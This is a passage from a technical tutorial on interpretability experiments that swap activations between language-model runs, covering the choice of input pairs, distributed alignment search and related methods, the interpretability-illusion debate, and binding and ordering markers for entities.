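| Moves | White discs at the end | Black discs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| d3, c3, f5, e3 | c3, d3, e3, **d4** | d5, e4, e5, f5 |
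| d3, e3, f5, c3 | c3, d3, e3 | **d4**, d5, e4, e5, f5 |

The boards are identical except for the disc on d4, which is black after the first move of both games. In one game, White plays c3 early, while e5 is still white, so the disc on d4 is trapped between two white discs and turns white. In the other, Black's f5 turns e5 black before White plays c3, so d4 stays black.

This difference changes Black's legal moves. The moves b2, c2, d2 and e2 are legal on both boards, but c4 is legal only if d4 is white, and f2 only if d4 is black. If an experimenter takes the first game as the base and copies the colour of d4 from the second, the model should stop treating c4 as legal and start treating f2 as legal.

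This pair still has a problem, because the games end in different moves and a vector copied at the last token could carry the fact that the last move was c3. If Black then plays c2 in both games, they end in the same token and d4 is still the only square that differs. White can then play d2 only if d4 is white, and c5 only if d4 is black.

The boxes data has a similar constraint. It contains only one object of each kind, so "the jar is in Box 2" and "the jar is in Box 3" cannot both be true. It makes more sense to treat the jar's location as one variable with several values than to use a separate yes-or-no variable for each box.

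In stories about everyday events, the constraint can come from common sense. Prakash and colleagues first considered BigToM, an existing set of belief stories. In one of its stories, a gate opens and releases water, causing a flood. If the gate stays closed, the later flood makes no sense. This was one reason they wrote CausalToM, in which any character, container or drink can change without affecting the rest of the story.

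An edit can also make a later instruction impossible to carry out. Suppose the base puts the jar in Box 2 and later says "Remove the jar from Box 2". If the source puts the jar in Box 3 instead, there is no jar in Box 2 to remove. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* as one reason the remove operation is hard to study with swaps. The experimenter could change the removal sentence as well, but then the stories would differ in two places and perhaps in more than one variable.

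The alternative is to use the impossible text deliberately. Tang and colleagues wrote prompts with an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, then asked what Box 3 contains. The simulator in step 1 would reject this story and so can't provide the correct answer. They had to add a rule that removing an item from the wrong box does nothing.

A source story can be useful even when its question has no answer. In the boxes experiments by Prakash and colleagues, a base story puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and its question is about Box X. The source story puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and its question varies with the hypothesis being tested.

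| Hypothesis about the copied activations | Box the source asks about | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| they hold the object | Box B | cup |
| they hold the object's position | Box C, third in the list | cross |
| they hold the label in the question | Box Y | pot |

The source story has no Box Y, so the model has no correct answer to give there. But if the copied activations hold only the label, they should direct the base run to its own Box Y. The experimenter can't filter this source for correct answers and has to verify in some other way that the model processed the label normally.

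### Sources and orders that serve as controls

A swap that changes the answer as predicted is more convincing if other swaps at the same address do not. One useful comparison is a swap from an unrelated source, with different objects and labels and a question about a different box. Prakash and colleagues used such sources to find which attention heads matter for the box task. If replacing a head's output with one from an unrelated story makes the correct answer much less likely, the head was contributing something. This test cannot identify the variable, because almost everything differs between the two inputs. But if a matched source lowers the probability of the base's answer no more than an unrelated one does, that drop is not evidence for the variable in question. The matched source has to raise the probability of the answer that the causal model predicts.

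The choice of source can also change the task, as Mueller and colleagues point out for the sentences about Mary and John. If the source replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model chooses the right person over a random name, rather than over the other person in the sentence.

Another control uses a source input with the same state but a different history. If the copied activations hold the current state and nothing else that affects the answer, swapping them should not change the answer. A simple example is the key that reaches the red box by way of either the blue box or the green one. The two Othello games give a better example. If Black's fifth move is b2 instead of c2, it flips the white disc on c3 in both games, and also the one on d4 in the game where d4 is white. The boards are then identical, although White's moves came in a different order.

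The expected effect of a swap at the fifth token depends on the fifth move. If both games end in b2, the swap should not change which moves the model predicts as legal, but if both end in c2, it should change them to fit the colour of d4. The c2 pair is necessary because a vector that the model ignores would pass the b2 test. If the predicted legal moves change after b2, the copied vector must contain something about the order of play that the model uses.

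Order can mislead in language too, since a model may favour whatever it read last. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tell their models that two characters each painted a cup a different colour and that an observer saw only one of them, then ask what colour the observer thinks the cup is. The researchers randomise who paints last, independently of whom the observer sees, and report accuracy separately for the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the orders, which suggests that recency explains part of its success.

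Each story in which the model has to infer a belief also mentions two colours, so that the model can't succeed by repeating the only colour it has read. On a harder task, about what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the story mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

Clause order matters for swaps even if the model has no preference for recent words. Suppose that both stories in every pair mention the relevant fact second. Swapping activations that encode "the second one" would then produce the same answer as swapping activations that have no effect, while swapping activations that encode the object's name would often produce a different answer. Varying the order between base and source distinguishes all three cases.

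### Boxes, belief stories and edited pictures

The data sets differ in how much of this work they have already done.

| | Boxes | CausalToM | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described world | seven boxes, 100 possible objects | two characters, two containers, two contents | one picture, with something to count |
| Ready-made pairs | no | yes | yes |
| Size | 2,200 scenarios, 91 questions each | 80 pairs per experiment | 197 pairs |
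| Changes over time | up to 12 operations | each character fills one container | none |
| Answer | up to three objects | one content, or "unknown" | a number from 1 to 9 |
| Kept only if answered correctly | left to the experimenter | yes | no |

The boxes have the most varied states, but when a box holds three objects, the model can list them in any order, so a swap has no single correct next token to test for. Prakash and colleagues therefore used one object per box. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) criticises the box task for a different reason, which is that following objects through abstract places called Box 1 and Box 2 is unlike the updating that readers do with ordinary prose. The paper tests models on naturalistic narratives instead and finds that they do far better than earlier work reported. A swap experiment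 on boxes could therefore miss a mechanism that the same model uses in ordinary stories, or find one that it uses only for lists.

CausalToM makes it easy to vary one thing at a time. Prakash and colleagues drew on lists of 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 contents, with one story template that leaves out who can see whom and three that state it. The main weakness is that each story has only two drinks. In the pair with coffee, tea and beer, the model should answer "beer" if the copied vector points to the first drink. But it could also answer "beer" if the swap merely stops it from answering "coffee", because beer is the only other drink in the base story. A third character with a third drink would separate these explanations. Eighty pairs is also a small sample for measuring a partial effect, since a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

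The edited pictures are closer to what a model might receive outside a laboratory, but the normal picture always shows the familiar number and the edited one an unfamiliar number. Each pair therefore differs both in the count and in whether the picture looks as expected. If copying a vector from the edited run into the normal run makes "two" less likely and "three" more likely for the ostrich, the vector may contain the number three, or it may contain only a sign that something about the animal is odd, which weakens the usual answer. Pairs in which both pictures show an unusual number, such as an ostrich with three legs and one with four, would remove this ambiguity.

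## Choosing which activations to swap

Once the input pairs are ready, the experimenter must choose which activations to copy. Researchers usually start with large groups of activations to find roughly where the network represents the variable, then look for a smaller group that works as well.

### Whole vectors, then attention heads

The coarsest search copies the whole residual-stream vector at one layer and token, then repeats this for other layers and tokens and compares the scores. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers, so a 50-token prompt has 1,300 combinations of layer and token, and each needs its own swap for every pair of inputs. Mueller and colleagues reduced the number of swaps by trying only a few tokens per layer, such as the last token and the label of the correct option.

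*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a swap of this kind on GPT-2 small. The base text is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". The source text reverses the two names in the first sentence, but John still gives the book. The swapped variable is the position of the repeated name, "John", which comes second in the base and first in the source. The answer to both texts is "Mary", but if the swap copies the source's position into the base run, the model should avoid the first name and answer "John". Copying the whole last-token vector after layer 8 (counting from 0) had this effect in 54.8% of cases.

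To find out which part of the network supplied the position, the experimenter can copy the output of a single attention head. Each head computes a vector $a$ and adds it to the residual stream, so the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})$$

and whatever the other heads wrote stays in place. Mueller and colleagues did this with the four heads already known to carry the repeated name's identity and position. They tried every way of assigning whole heads to the two signals, and found that three heads fitted the position best and the fourth fitted the name.

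Their causal model predicted GPT-2's preferences better when they copied only part of each head's output. The squared error fell from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position signal and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name signal. This makes sense if each head's output mixes the two signals, because copying all of it would also copy some of the wrong one.

### Copying part of a vector

A *subspace swap* copies the part of a vector that lies along some chosen directions and leaves the rest alone:

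$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the chosen subspace, removing everything perpendicular to it. For a single direction given by a unit vector $v$, $P = vv^\top$. For $k$ perpendicular unit vectors stacked as the columns of $R$, $P = RR^\top$. If $P$ is the identity, this is the whole-vector swap.

Suppose a network's vectors have only two numbers each. A story's key location varies along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the kind of object varies along the perpendicular direction $w = (0.8, -0.6)$. The base vector is $(3, 1)$ and the source vector is $(1, 5)$.

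1. The difference between source and base is $(-2, 4)$.
2. Its length along $v$ is $0.6 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times 4 = 2$.
3. The swap adds $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ to the base, which gives $(4.2, 2.6)$.

| Vector | Location (along $v$) | Object (along $w$) |
|---|---|---|
| base (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| source (1, 5) | 4.6 | −2.2 |
| after the swap (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The new vector, $(4.2, 2.6)$, has the source's location and the base's object. Copying the second neuron instead would give $(3, 5)$, with a location of 5.8 and an object of −0.6. Both facts would change, and neither would have its source value. Geiger and colleagues call the swap along $v$ a *distributed* interchange intervention because the variable is spread across neurons. Neither story produces $(4.2, 2.6)$, and perhaps no other story does either.

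### Learning the directions

In a real network nobody knows $v$ in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it from examples. As Mueller and colleagues and Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, describe it, the method works like this:

1. Choose an address in the network and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Start with $k$ random perpendicular directions, the columns of $R$.
3. Take a base and a source from the training pairs, and get the predicted answer $\hat{y}$ from the causal model.
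4. Run the network on both inputs, apply the subspace swap at the chosen address, and let the base run finish.
5. Compute the loss, which is small when the swapped network gives the predicted answer a high probability:

$$L(R) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \log p\big(\hat{y}_{b,s} \mid b,\ \text{swap along } R \text{ from } s\big)$$

6. Adjust $R$ to reduce the loss, keeping its columns perpendicular and of length 1. The network's own weights stay frozen.
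7. After training, freeze $R$ too, and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The experimenter repeats this for each address and each $k$. Because the network's weights are frozen, training can't teach it the task and can only change which directions the swap copies. That still leaves many numbers to fit. In one run on multiple-choice questions, Chang and colleagues ended up with 32 dimensions of Gemma's 2,304-number vector, which required fitting about 74,000 numbers. Mueller and colleagues' version of that task has only around 100 training examples.

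The final test therefore has to use inputs that were not in the training set. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on different names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that overfitting is a concern when the training set contains few names.

Varied source inputs also seem to matter more than careful pairing, at least on one task. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option, using the model's own answers as targets. Shuffling which of the benchmark's source prompts went with which base barely changed IIA, which fell from 89.94% to 89.87%. IIA dropped to 84.24% when they drew sources only from the smaller set of prompts that served as bases.

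DAS also works on vectors other than the residual stream, so it can trace where a variable enters the stream. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, learned one direction for the name position at each of several points around layer 8 of GPT-2. The IIA was about 11% for the vector entering the layer, 48% for the output of its attention step, and 69% for the vector leaving the layer. The attention step therefore seems to add most of the signal.

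Every head in that layer scored 0% when tested alone, and even the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. A search that tests heads one at a time and counts only changed answers would have missed the signal.

### Selecting from a fixed set of directions

*Desiderata-based masking* starts from precomputed directions and learns which of them to copy. The desiderata are the answers the experimenter wants the swap to produce. Huang and colleagues call the method differential binary masking.

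The simplest set of directions is the individual neurons. Another is the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most. To find them, the experimenter stacks vectors from many inputs as the rows of a matrix, subtracts the average row from each, and computes the matrix's singular vectors. The experimenter can also skip the subtraction and use the singular vectors of the raw matrix. Neither computation uses the causal model, so the resulting components aren't labeled with variables such as "location".

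Each direction $u_i$ then gets a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_i m_i\,\big(u_i^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,u_i$$

Training uses the same kind of loss as DAS, plus a penalty on the sum of the weights so that the mask selects few directions. It gradually pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so the final mask either copies a direction completely or leaves it alone. For Gemma, the method learns at most 2,304 numbers at each address, far fewer than DAS learns with 32 dimensions. But if the variable lies at an angle between two components, the mask has to copy both or miss part of it.

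An experimenter can do the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder, though their directions are not perpendicular and the autoencoder usually reconstructs the original vector imperfectly.

### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods in MIB. The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two columns come from questions about cities, where the swap should, for example, change a city's continent but not its language. Muratore and Mathis supplied the scores for random directions.

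| What the swap copies | Option position (Gemma) | Carry in addition (Llama) | Continent (Gemma) | Country (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random directions | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | – | – |
| whole vector | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) |
| selected neurons | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) |
| selected principal components | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) |
| selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) |
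| subspace learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) |

DAS scores highest in all four columns, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that adjusts its directions to fit the causal model. More surprisingly, selecting ordinary neurons works about as well as selecting principal components or autoencoder features, and often better. Principal components may average poorly on the option position because the data set is too small to estimate them well.

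A swap with no effect would score about 50% on the city prompts, because the answer should stay the same in half of them. DAS scores well above that for the continent but only 7 points above it on average for the country.

The city questions come from RAVEL, the earlier benchmark by Huang and colleagues, which reports the two parts of this score separately. *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target fact as intended, and *isolation* is the share that leave other facts unchanged. The overall score is their average. For example, swapping in the continent from a source about Tokyo should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still end in "French".

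They tested Llama2-7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. On entities held out of the methods' training, swapping the whole vector scored 40.5%, selected neurons 52.2% and DAS 56.5%. If the model answers every base prompt correctly, a swap that does nothing would score about 50% here too, because its Cause would be near zero and its Isolation perfect. Copying the whole vector scores lower because it changes all the facts at once.

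The usual DAS loss rewards only Cause. Huang and colleagues added a second term that rewards leaving the other answers unchanged. This *multi-task* version reached 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompt templates. The difference was clearest for cities, where swapping the continent subspace with ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The multi-task version mostly removed such side effects.

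All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model stores these facts. In such cases, the experimenter may have found a subspace for which part of the world a city is in, and should not label it "country".

### Searching faster

DAS learns a subspace at a location in the model that the researcher has to choose beforehand. Trying every layer of Gemma with several subspace sizes took Chang and colleagues about 510 minutes on the multiple-choice task. Their method, PLOT, narrows down the locations before any subspace learning starts.

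It first computes an *effect signature* for every candidate site, which can be a layer, a block of neurons or a group of principal components. The program swaps that site on a set of input pairs and records how the output probabilities change. It also swaps each variable in the causal model and records how the program's answer changes. A site that carries a variable should have a signature similar to that variable's.

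The matching step uses *optimal transport*, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here it spreads each variable's weight over the candidate sites, and the penalty for a match grows with the difference between the signatures. A relaxed version lets irrelevant sites receive almost no weight. PLOT first matches variables to whole layers, then divides the best layer into smaller groups of directions and matches again. The result can be used directly as a swap or to choose where to train DAS.

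| Method | Average IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 89.6% | 510 min |
| DAS at the layers PLOT chose | 87.5% | 25 min |
| PLOT alone, principal components | 86.1% | 68 min |
| mask over principal components | 85.7% | 15 min |

PLOT made DAS about 20 times faster but lowered its score by 2 points. The mask over principal components was faster still, and its score is within the run-to-run variation of both PLOT versions. On this task, PLOT is useful mainly for speeding up DAS. When PLOT builds the swap itself, it also tunes how strongly to apply it, so the swap may copy only part of the source's value or overshoot it. Its scores in that case are for a slightly different operation from an ordinary subspace swap.

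### When a learned subspace opens a new route

All of these searches select for directions that produce the predicted answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction may produce that answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion and show it in a network small enough to calculate by hand.

The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

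$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the output is always $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

We now use 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and swap along the direction halfway between the first two values, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$.

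1. The difference between source and base is $(4, 0, 4)$, and its length along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$.
2. The swap adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base vector $(1, 0, 1)$, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$.
3. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The answer matches the source's exactly, although the swap did not change the third value. Copying either of the other two values alone would not change the answer, because the first is *disconnected* and the second is *dormant*. Copying along a direction that mixes them changes the second value by an amount that depends on the first, and this change in the second value affects the answer.

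A transformer's feed-forward step is a likely place for this. In the small GPT-2, it expands each vector to 3,072 hidden numbers, then compresses them to 768 before adding the result to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find the name position in the hidden layer of feed-forward layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it. Earlier work had found that this feed-forward layer made no significant contribution to the task.

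| What the swap copies | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The shift measures how far the swap closes the gap between the logits of the two names. A shift of 0% means nothing has changed, and a shift above 100% means the preference has reversed. Swapping one direction in the hidden layer has a larger effect than swapping the whole layer. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect later computation eliminates most of the effect. The illusion also occurred with 100-dimensional subspaces.

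In the residual stream, by contrast, all three swaps have similar effects. No part of the stream is strictly disconnected, so the researchers removed the part that three heads known to copy names do not read. They also compared the learned direction with the one those heads are most sensitive to. The cosine similarity was 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions, so DAS can evidently find a direction that the model uses.

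### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and say these are facts about how the network represents information. They argue partly that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the small network, the third hidden value is clearly the one that carries $x$. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ contains a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. When Wu and colleagues swap along the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8, so 80% of the effect is lost.

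This calculation leaves the remainder at its shortened length of about 0.45, but a swap along a direction needs a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction also gives the full effect when rescaled, because in this network the readable part of every direction lies on the same line. So the test can't distinguish the two directions here. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part can point in many directions.

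More generally, inputs usually vary the activations in some directions that the next step doesn't use, so a direction can be right even if the next step doesn't use a large part of it.

They also question how much the experiments show. The learned direction in the hidden layer changed only 4.2% of answers, on a task where GPT-2 is right more than 90% of the time, and they would call that a failure to find the variable. The shift in preference can look large even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 50.5% to 50.25% and "John" has the rest, the gap between them halves, which counts as a 50% shift, but the answer is still "Mary". Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with shifts of this size would change the answer.

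A second experiment, in the larger GPT2-XL, did change answers, for instance making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But it used a separately trained direction for each pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, training may only have found a direction that produces the source's answer for that pair, and the experiment did not test the directions on new facts.

Both sides accept that in the small network the distinction depends on how we describe it, because rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction serve as the third value. In a transformer, the same rotation would have to mix feed-forward activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model holds its own hidden copy of the signal.

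The whole-layer swap seems to be the best evidence of what the model uses in an ordinary run. Copying everything in the hidden layer did not move the answer towards the predicted one, so the layer as a whole was not passing on the name's position. Makelov and colleagues have the better argument on this point. But an experimenter who required a high IIA on new examples would have rejected their GPT-2 direction anyway, so the danger is greatest when the score counts partial effects or the training set is tiny.

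### Why the alignment should be linear

A variable might not lie along straight directions, which Mueller and colleagues suggest is one reason nobody has found a clear carry variable. To allow for this, the experimenter could transform both vectors with an invertible non-linear function, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back.

Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps and cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that unrestricted non-linear alignments can fit almost any causal model. In the coin task, for example, suppose the swap covers all the activations of an early layer, where the network has recorded the start and the move but hasn't added them. The 25 stories give 25 different sets of activations, so a flexible enough function can memorise which story has which answer and give each set a coordinate for the final box.

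Copying the final box from a source with answer 4 into a base with answer 1 gives new coordinates. The function has to turn these back into activations, and it can choose any unused ones from which the network outputs 4. Doing this for every combination gives an IIA of 100% for a variable the network has not yet computed, because the function does the addition. The same construction works for other variables, as long as the program agrees with the network on ordinary inputs and the network can produce each predicted answer from some setting of its activations.

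Linear maps have much less freedom, but they can still overfit small data sets. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear map can usually assign any labels to 25 vectors. Restricting the map to be linear helps most when there are many more examples than it can memorise.

### Checks on a learned subspace

Testing on held-out values is a direct check for memorisation. If DAS was trained on keys in red and blue boxes, the test should include keys in green boxes, and preferably new wording. RAVEL tests new values and new wording separately, holding out entities in one split and prompt templates in another. Passing these tests doesn't rule out the subspace illusion, though, which Makelov and colleagues found on held-out names and templates.

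Swapping random subspaces with the same number of dimensions tests whether copying that much of the vector is enough to produce the score. In Muratore and Mathis's experiments, it was never enough. This control is fairly easy to beat, because nobody trained the random directions to produce the predicted answers.

A stricter control is to run the whole search on a network with random weights. If DAS still succeeds, the search can create the effect without anything the network learned. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 with random matrices and found a direction in its hidden layer with an even stronger effect than with the trained weights. A search in the residual stream needs its own version of this control.

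The experimenter can also remove the subspace in an ordinary run, with no source input. The usual way is to replace the part of the vector inside the subspace with its average over many inputs, $\bar{h}$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - P\,(h - \bar{h})$$

If the model relies on the subspace, removing it should make the model's ordinary answers worse, and experiments on characters' beliefs use removal as this test. But removal is also a swap, with the average vector as its source, so it can activate the same route that the model doesn't normally use. In the three-value network, removing the illusory direction makes the output equal to the average input whatever $x$ is. The direction therefore passes the removal test too, and the experimenter still has to compare swapping it with swapping the whole component, and check which parts of the direction can affect later layers.

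## Swapping what a container or entity holds

An early swap experiment moved the representation of an empty beaker from one text to another. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, fine-tuned BART and T5 on the texts about beakers that Kim and Schuster later reanalysed. Both models have an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the continuation from those vectors. The encoder attends both forwards and backwards, so the vectors at beaker 2's initial description can reflect a later instruction.

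The experiment used two texts with the same initial contents. The first ends by draining all of beaker 1, and the second by draining all of beaker 2. The researchers encoded both, then replaced the vectors at beaker 2's initial description in the first text with those from the second. That description has the same words in both texts, so the swap is not equivalent to editing the text. Neither text leaves both beakers empty, but the mixed encoding should make the decoder treat both as empty and stop generating instructions that pour, drain or mix either one.

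The table gives the percentage of generated instructions that fit each description, for BART and then T5.

| What the decoder receives | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| first text | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 | 20.4 / 37.9 |
| second text | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 | 16.1 / 29.1 |
| first text, with beaker 2 from the second | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 57.7 / 75.4 |

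The scores in the last column are above zero even without a swap because some instructions don't involve the beaker that is still full. The natural ceiling would be the score on a text that empties both beakers. Estimated from the scores for the separate texts, and assuming errors on the two beakers are independent, this would be about 84% for BART and 81% for T5. After the swap, T5 comes close to its ceiling, but BART falls well short.

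So the decoder uses what the encoder stores at a beaker's description, including the effect of a later instruction. But every swap in this experiment transfers the same value, "empty". The vectors might record that beaker 2 holds nothing, or only that an instruction has already acted on it, and the decoder would avoid the beaker in either case. A swap that changed a beaker's contents from two units of red to three units of green would be a more specific test.

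Li and colleagues' probe recovered the contents of all the beakers from T5 in only 14.3% of cases. They leave open whether errors in the stored state cause the models' mistakes. They also point out that their situations have only a few objects.

Swapping the vectors at beaker 2's initial description would do nothing in most current language models. These models attend only to earlier text, so those vectors would be identical in both texts. Later experiments often copy vectors from further on in the text, such as at the question or the last token, but this often transfers something other than the contents.

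### The object or a marker for it

When a model reaches the words "Box F contains the", the vector at that point could already encode the object. It could instead encode only a marker for where the object appears in the text, which the model uses to fetch the object in a later layer. Copying the vector into another input would be a *value swap* in the first case and a *marker swap* in the second.

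Here is a pair that tells them apart:

- **Base:** The apple is in Box F, the book is in Box G, the key is in Box H. Box F contains the
- **Source:** The cup is in Box R, the coin is in Box S, the hat is in Box T. Box T contains the

We copy the vector at the last token from the source run into the base run.

| What the copied vector supplies | Calculation in the base run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
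| the object | none, the answer is already there | hat |
| a marker for "third in the list" | fetch the third object | key |
| nothing the model uses | fetch the object in Box F | apple |

The value swap produces an object that appears only in the source text, while the marker swap produces one that appears only in the base text, because the base run uses the source's marker to search its own list. The marker swap only works if the copy happens before the model fetches the object, so the same pair of texts can give "key" when the copy is made at a middle layer and "hat" when it is made a few layers later.

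If both texts listed the same objects in the same order and differed only in which box the question was about, both hypotheses would predict "key". We could not tell from a perfect score on such pairs what the swap had moved.

### Binding IDs

A marker can help only if the model has attached matching markers to the box and the object. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call such a marker a *binding ID*, an abstract label that an entity shares with its attribute. The label doesn't depend on the particular entity or attribute. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B and short texts saying that two people live in the capitals of two countries. The model then has to name the city where one of them lives.

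Suppose the base text puts Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and the source puts Carol in Peru and Dave in Egypt. At every layer, the researchers replaced the vectors at the first country in the base text with those at the first country in the source, and kept the vectors of the other words at their base values. The model then placed the first person in the new country, so Alice would live in Lima, the capital of Peru, while its answer about the second person stayed the same.

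This rules out some simple explanations. Alice's vectors cannot contain her country, because the country comes after her name. The vectors at "Peru" may contain the name "Carol", but the model still connects them to Alice. The link must therefore be something the first person and the first country share across the two texts.

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model matches people to countries by their places in the text. They changed the position codes that attention uses, gradually moving the two people's vectors past each other until they had exchanged places. The answers barely changed. Doing the same with the countries caused a small drift, which they attribute to a general preference for whichever country is later. So once the model has written a marker into a vector, moving the vector does not change what it belongs to.

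They then changed the markers while leaving the people and countries alone. Their hypothesis was that each country's vector is a sum,

$$z = f(\text{country}) + b(k)$$

where $b(k)$ is the marker for the $k$-th pair, and that each person's vector has the same form. Subtracting the average vector of a first country from the average vector of a second country should cancel the countries and leave the difference between the markers:

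$$\Delta = b(2) - b(1)$$

The researchers estimated $\Delta$ from 500 samples. They added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the two markers. This edit uses an average over many runs rather than a single source run, so it is closer to steering than to an ordinary swap. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

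| Markers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| the countries' | 0% | 3% |
| the people's | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

The score compares only the two candidate answers, so 0% means the model gave the other person's city every time. Exchanging both sets of markers restored the original matches, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the size of the edit does not explain the result.

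The markers also seem to depend little on the text's subject. In texts with three people and three countries, the researchers erased the markers and replaced them with ones estimated from another task. The task's own markers gave an accuracy of 88%, and random directions stayed at chance, about a third. Markers from texts about fruits gave 80% and those from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, but markers from short biographies reached only 47%.

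Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the edits worked better in larger models. But they also describe a question-answering task where the model binds the entity and attribute directly, without a binding ID.

### Order of mention

When each entity has only one attribute, the first pair's binding ID could simply encode "first". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) defines an *ordering ID* as the place of an entity or attribute in the order of mention, whether or not the text relates it to anything. This term describes what the marker encodes rather than its function of connecting two things, which is what "binding ID" describes. In a simple list of boxes, the ordering ID and the binding ID coincide.

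One study ran Llama2-7B on lists of seven boxes with one object each, collected the vectors at the box label in the question, and computed their principal components. One text lists coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, and asks about the box with the coffee. In the middle layers, the vectors line up along one component in the order the boxes are mentioned. Moving the vector for the first box along this component should make the model name the object in a later box.

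| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Llama2-7B's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

In the three texts that Dai and colleagues print for this task, 15 of 18 edits give the expected object. They say the misses occur because each ordering ID covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can land in the same range twice or skip one. Because the edits don't copy values from a source run, they could push vectors to places that no text produces. Still, merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce such an orderly progression.

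Order of mention is easy to confuse with token position, because boxes mentioned later also appear further along in the text. One test added filler phrases of different lengths at the start, which shifts every token without changing the order of the boxes. The length of the filler had almost no correlation with the value along the ordering direction. Another test repeated an earlier statement so that the second box in one text had the same token position as the third box in another, and the vectors were still arranged by order of mention.

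The researchers also rewrote the texts to mention the same boxes and objects in the same order without saying which object is in which box. The boxes' ordering values still correlated strongly with those of the objects. So this direction mainly records order, and the model must use something else to represent that an object is in a box.

These experiments covered only vectors in the question, so they don't show how the model assigns the markers while reading the list. They also don't identify which parts of the model use the markers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another subspace for bindings. This subspace keeps its overall structure when the text is shuffled, and steering within it changes the models' answers.

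### From marker to object in the boxes circuit

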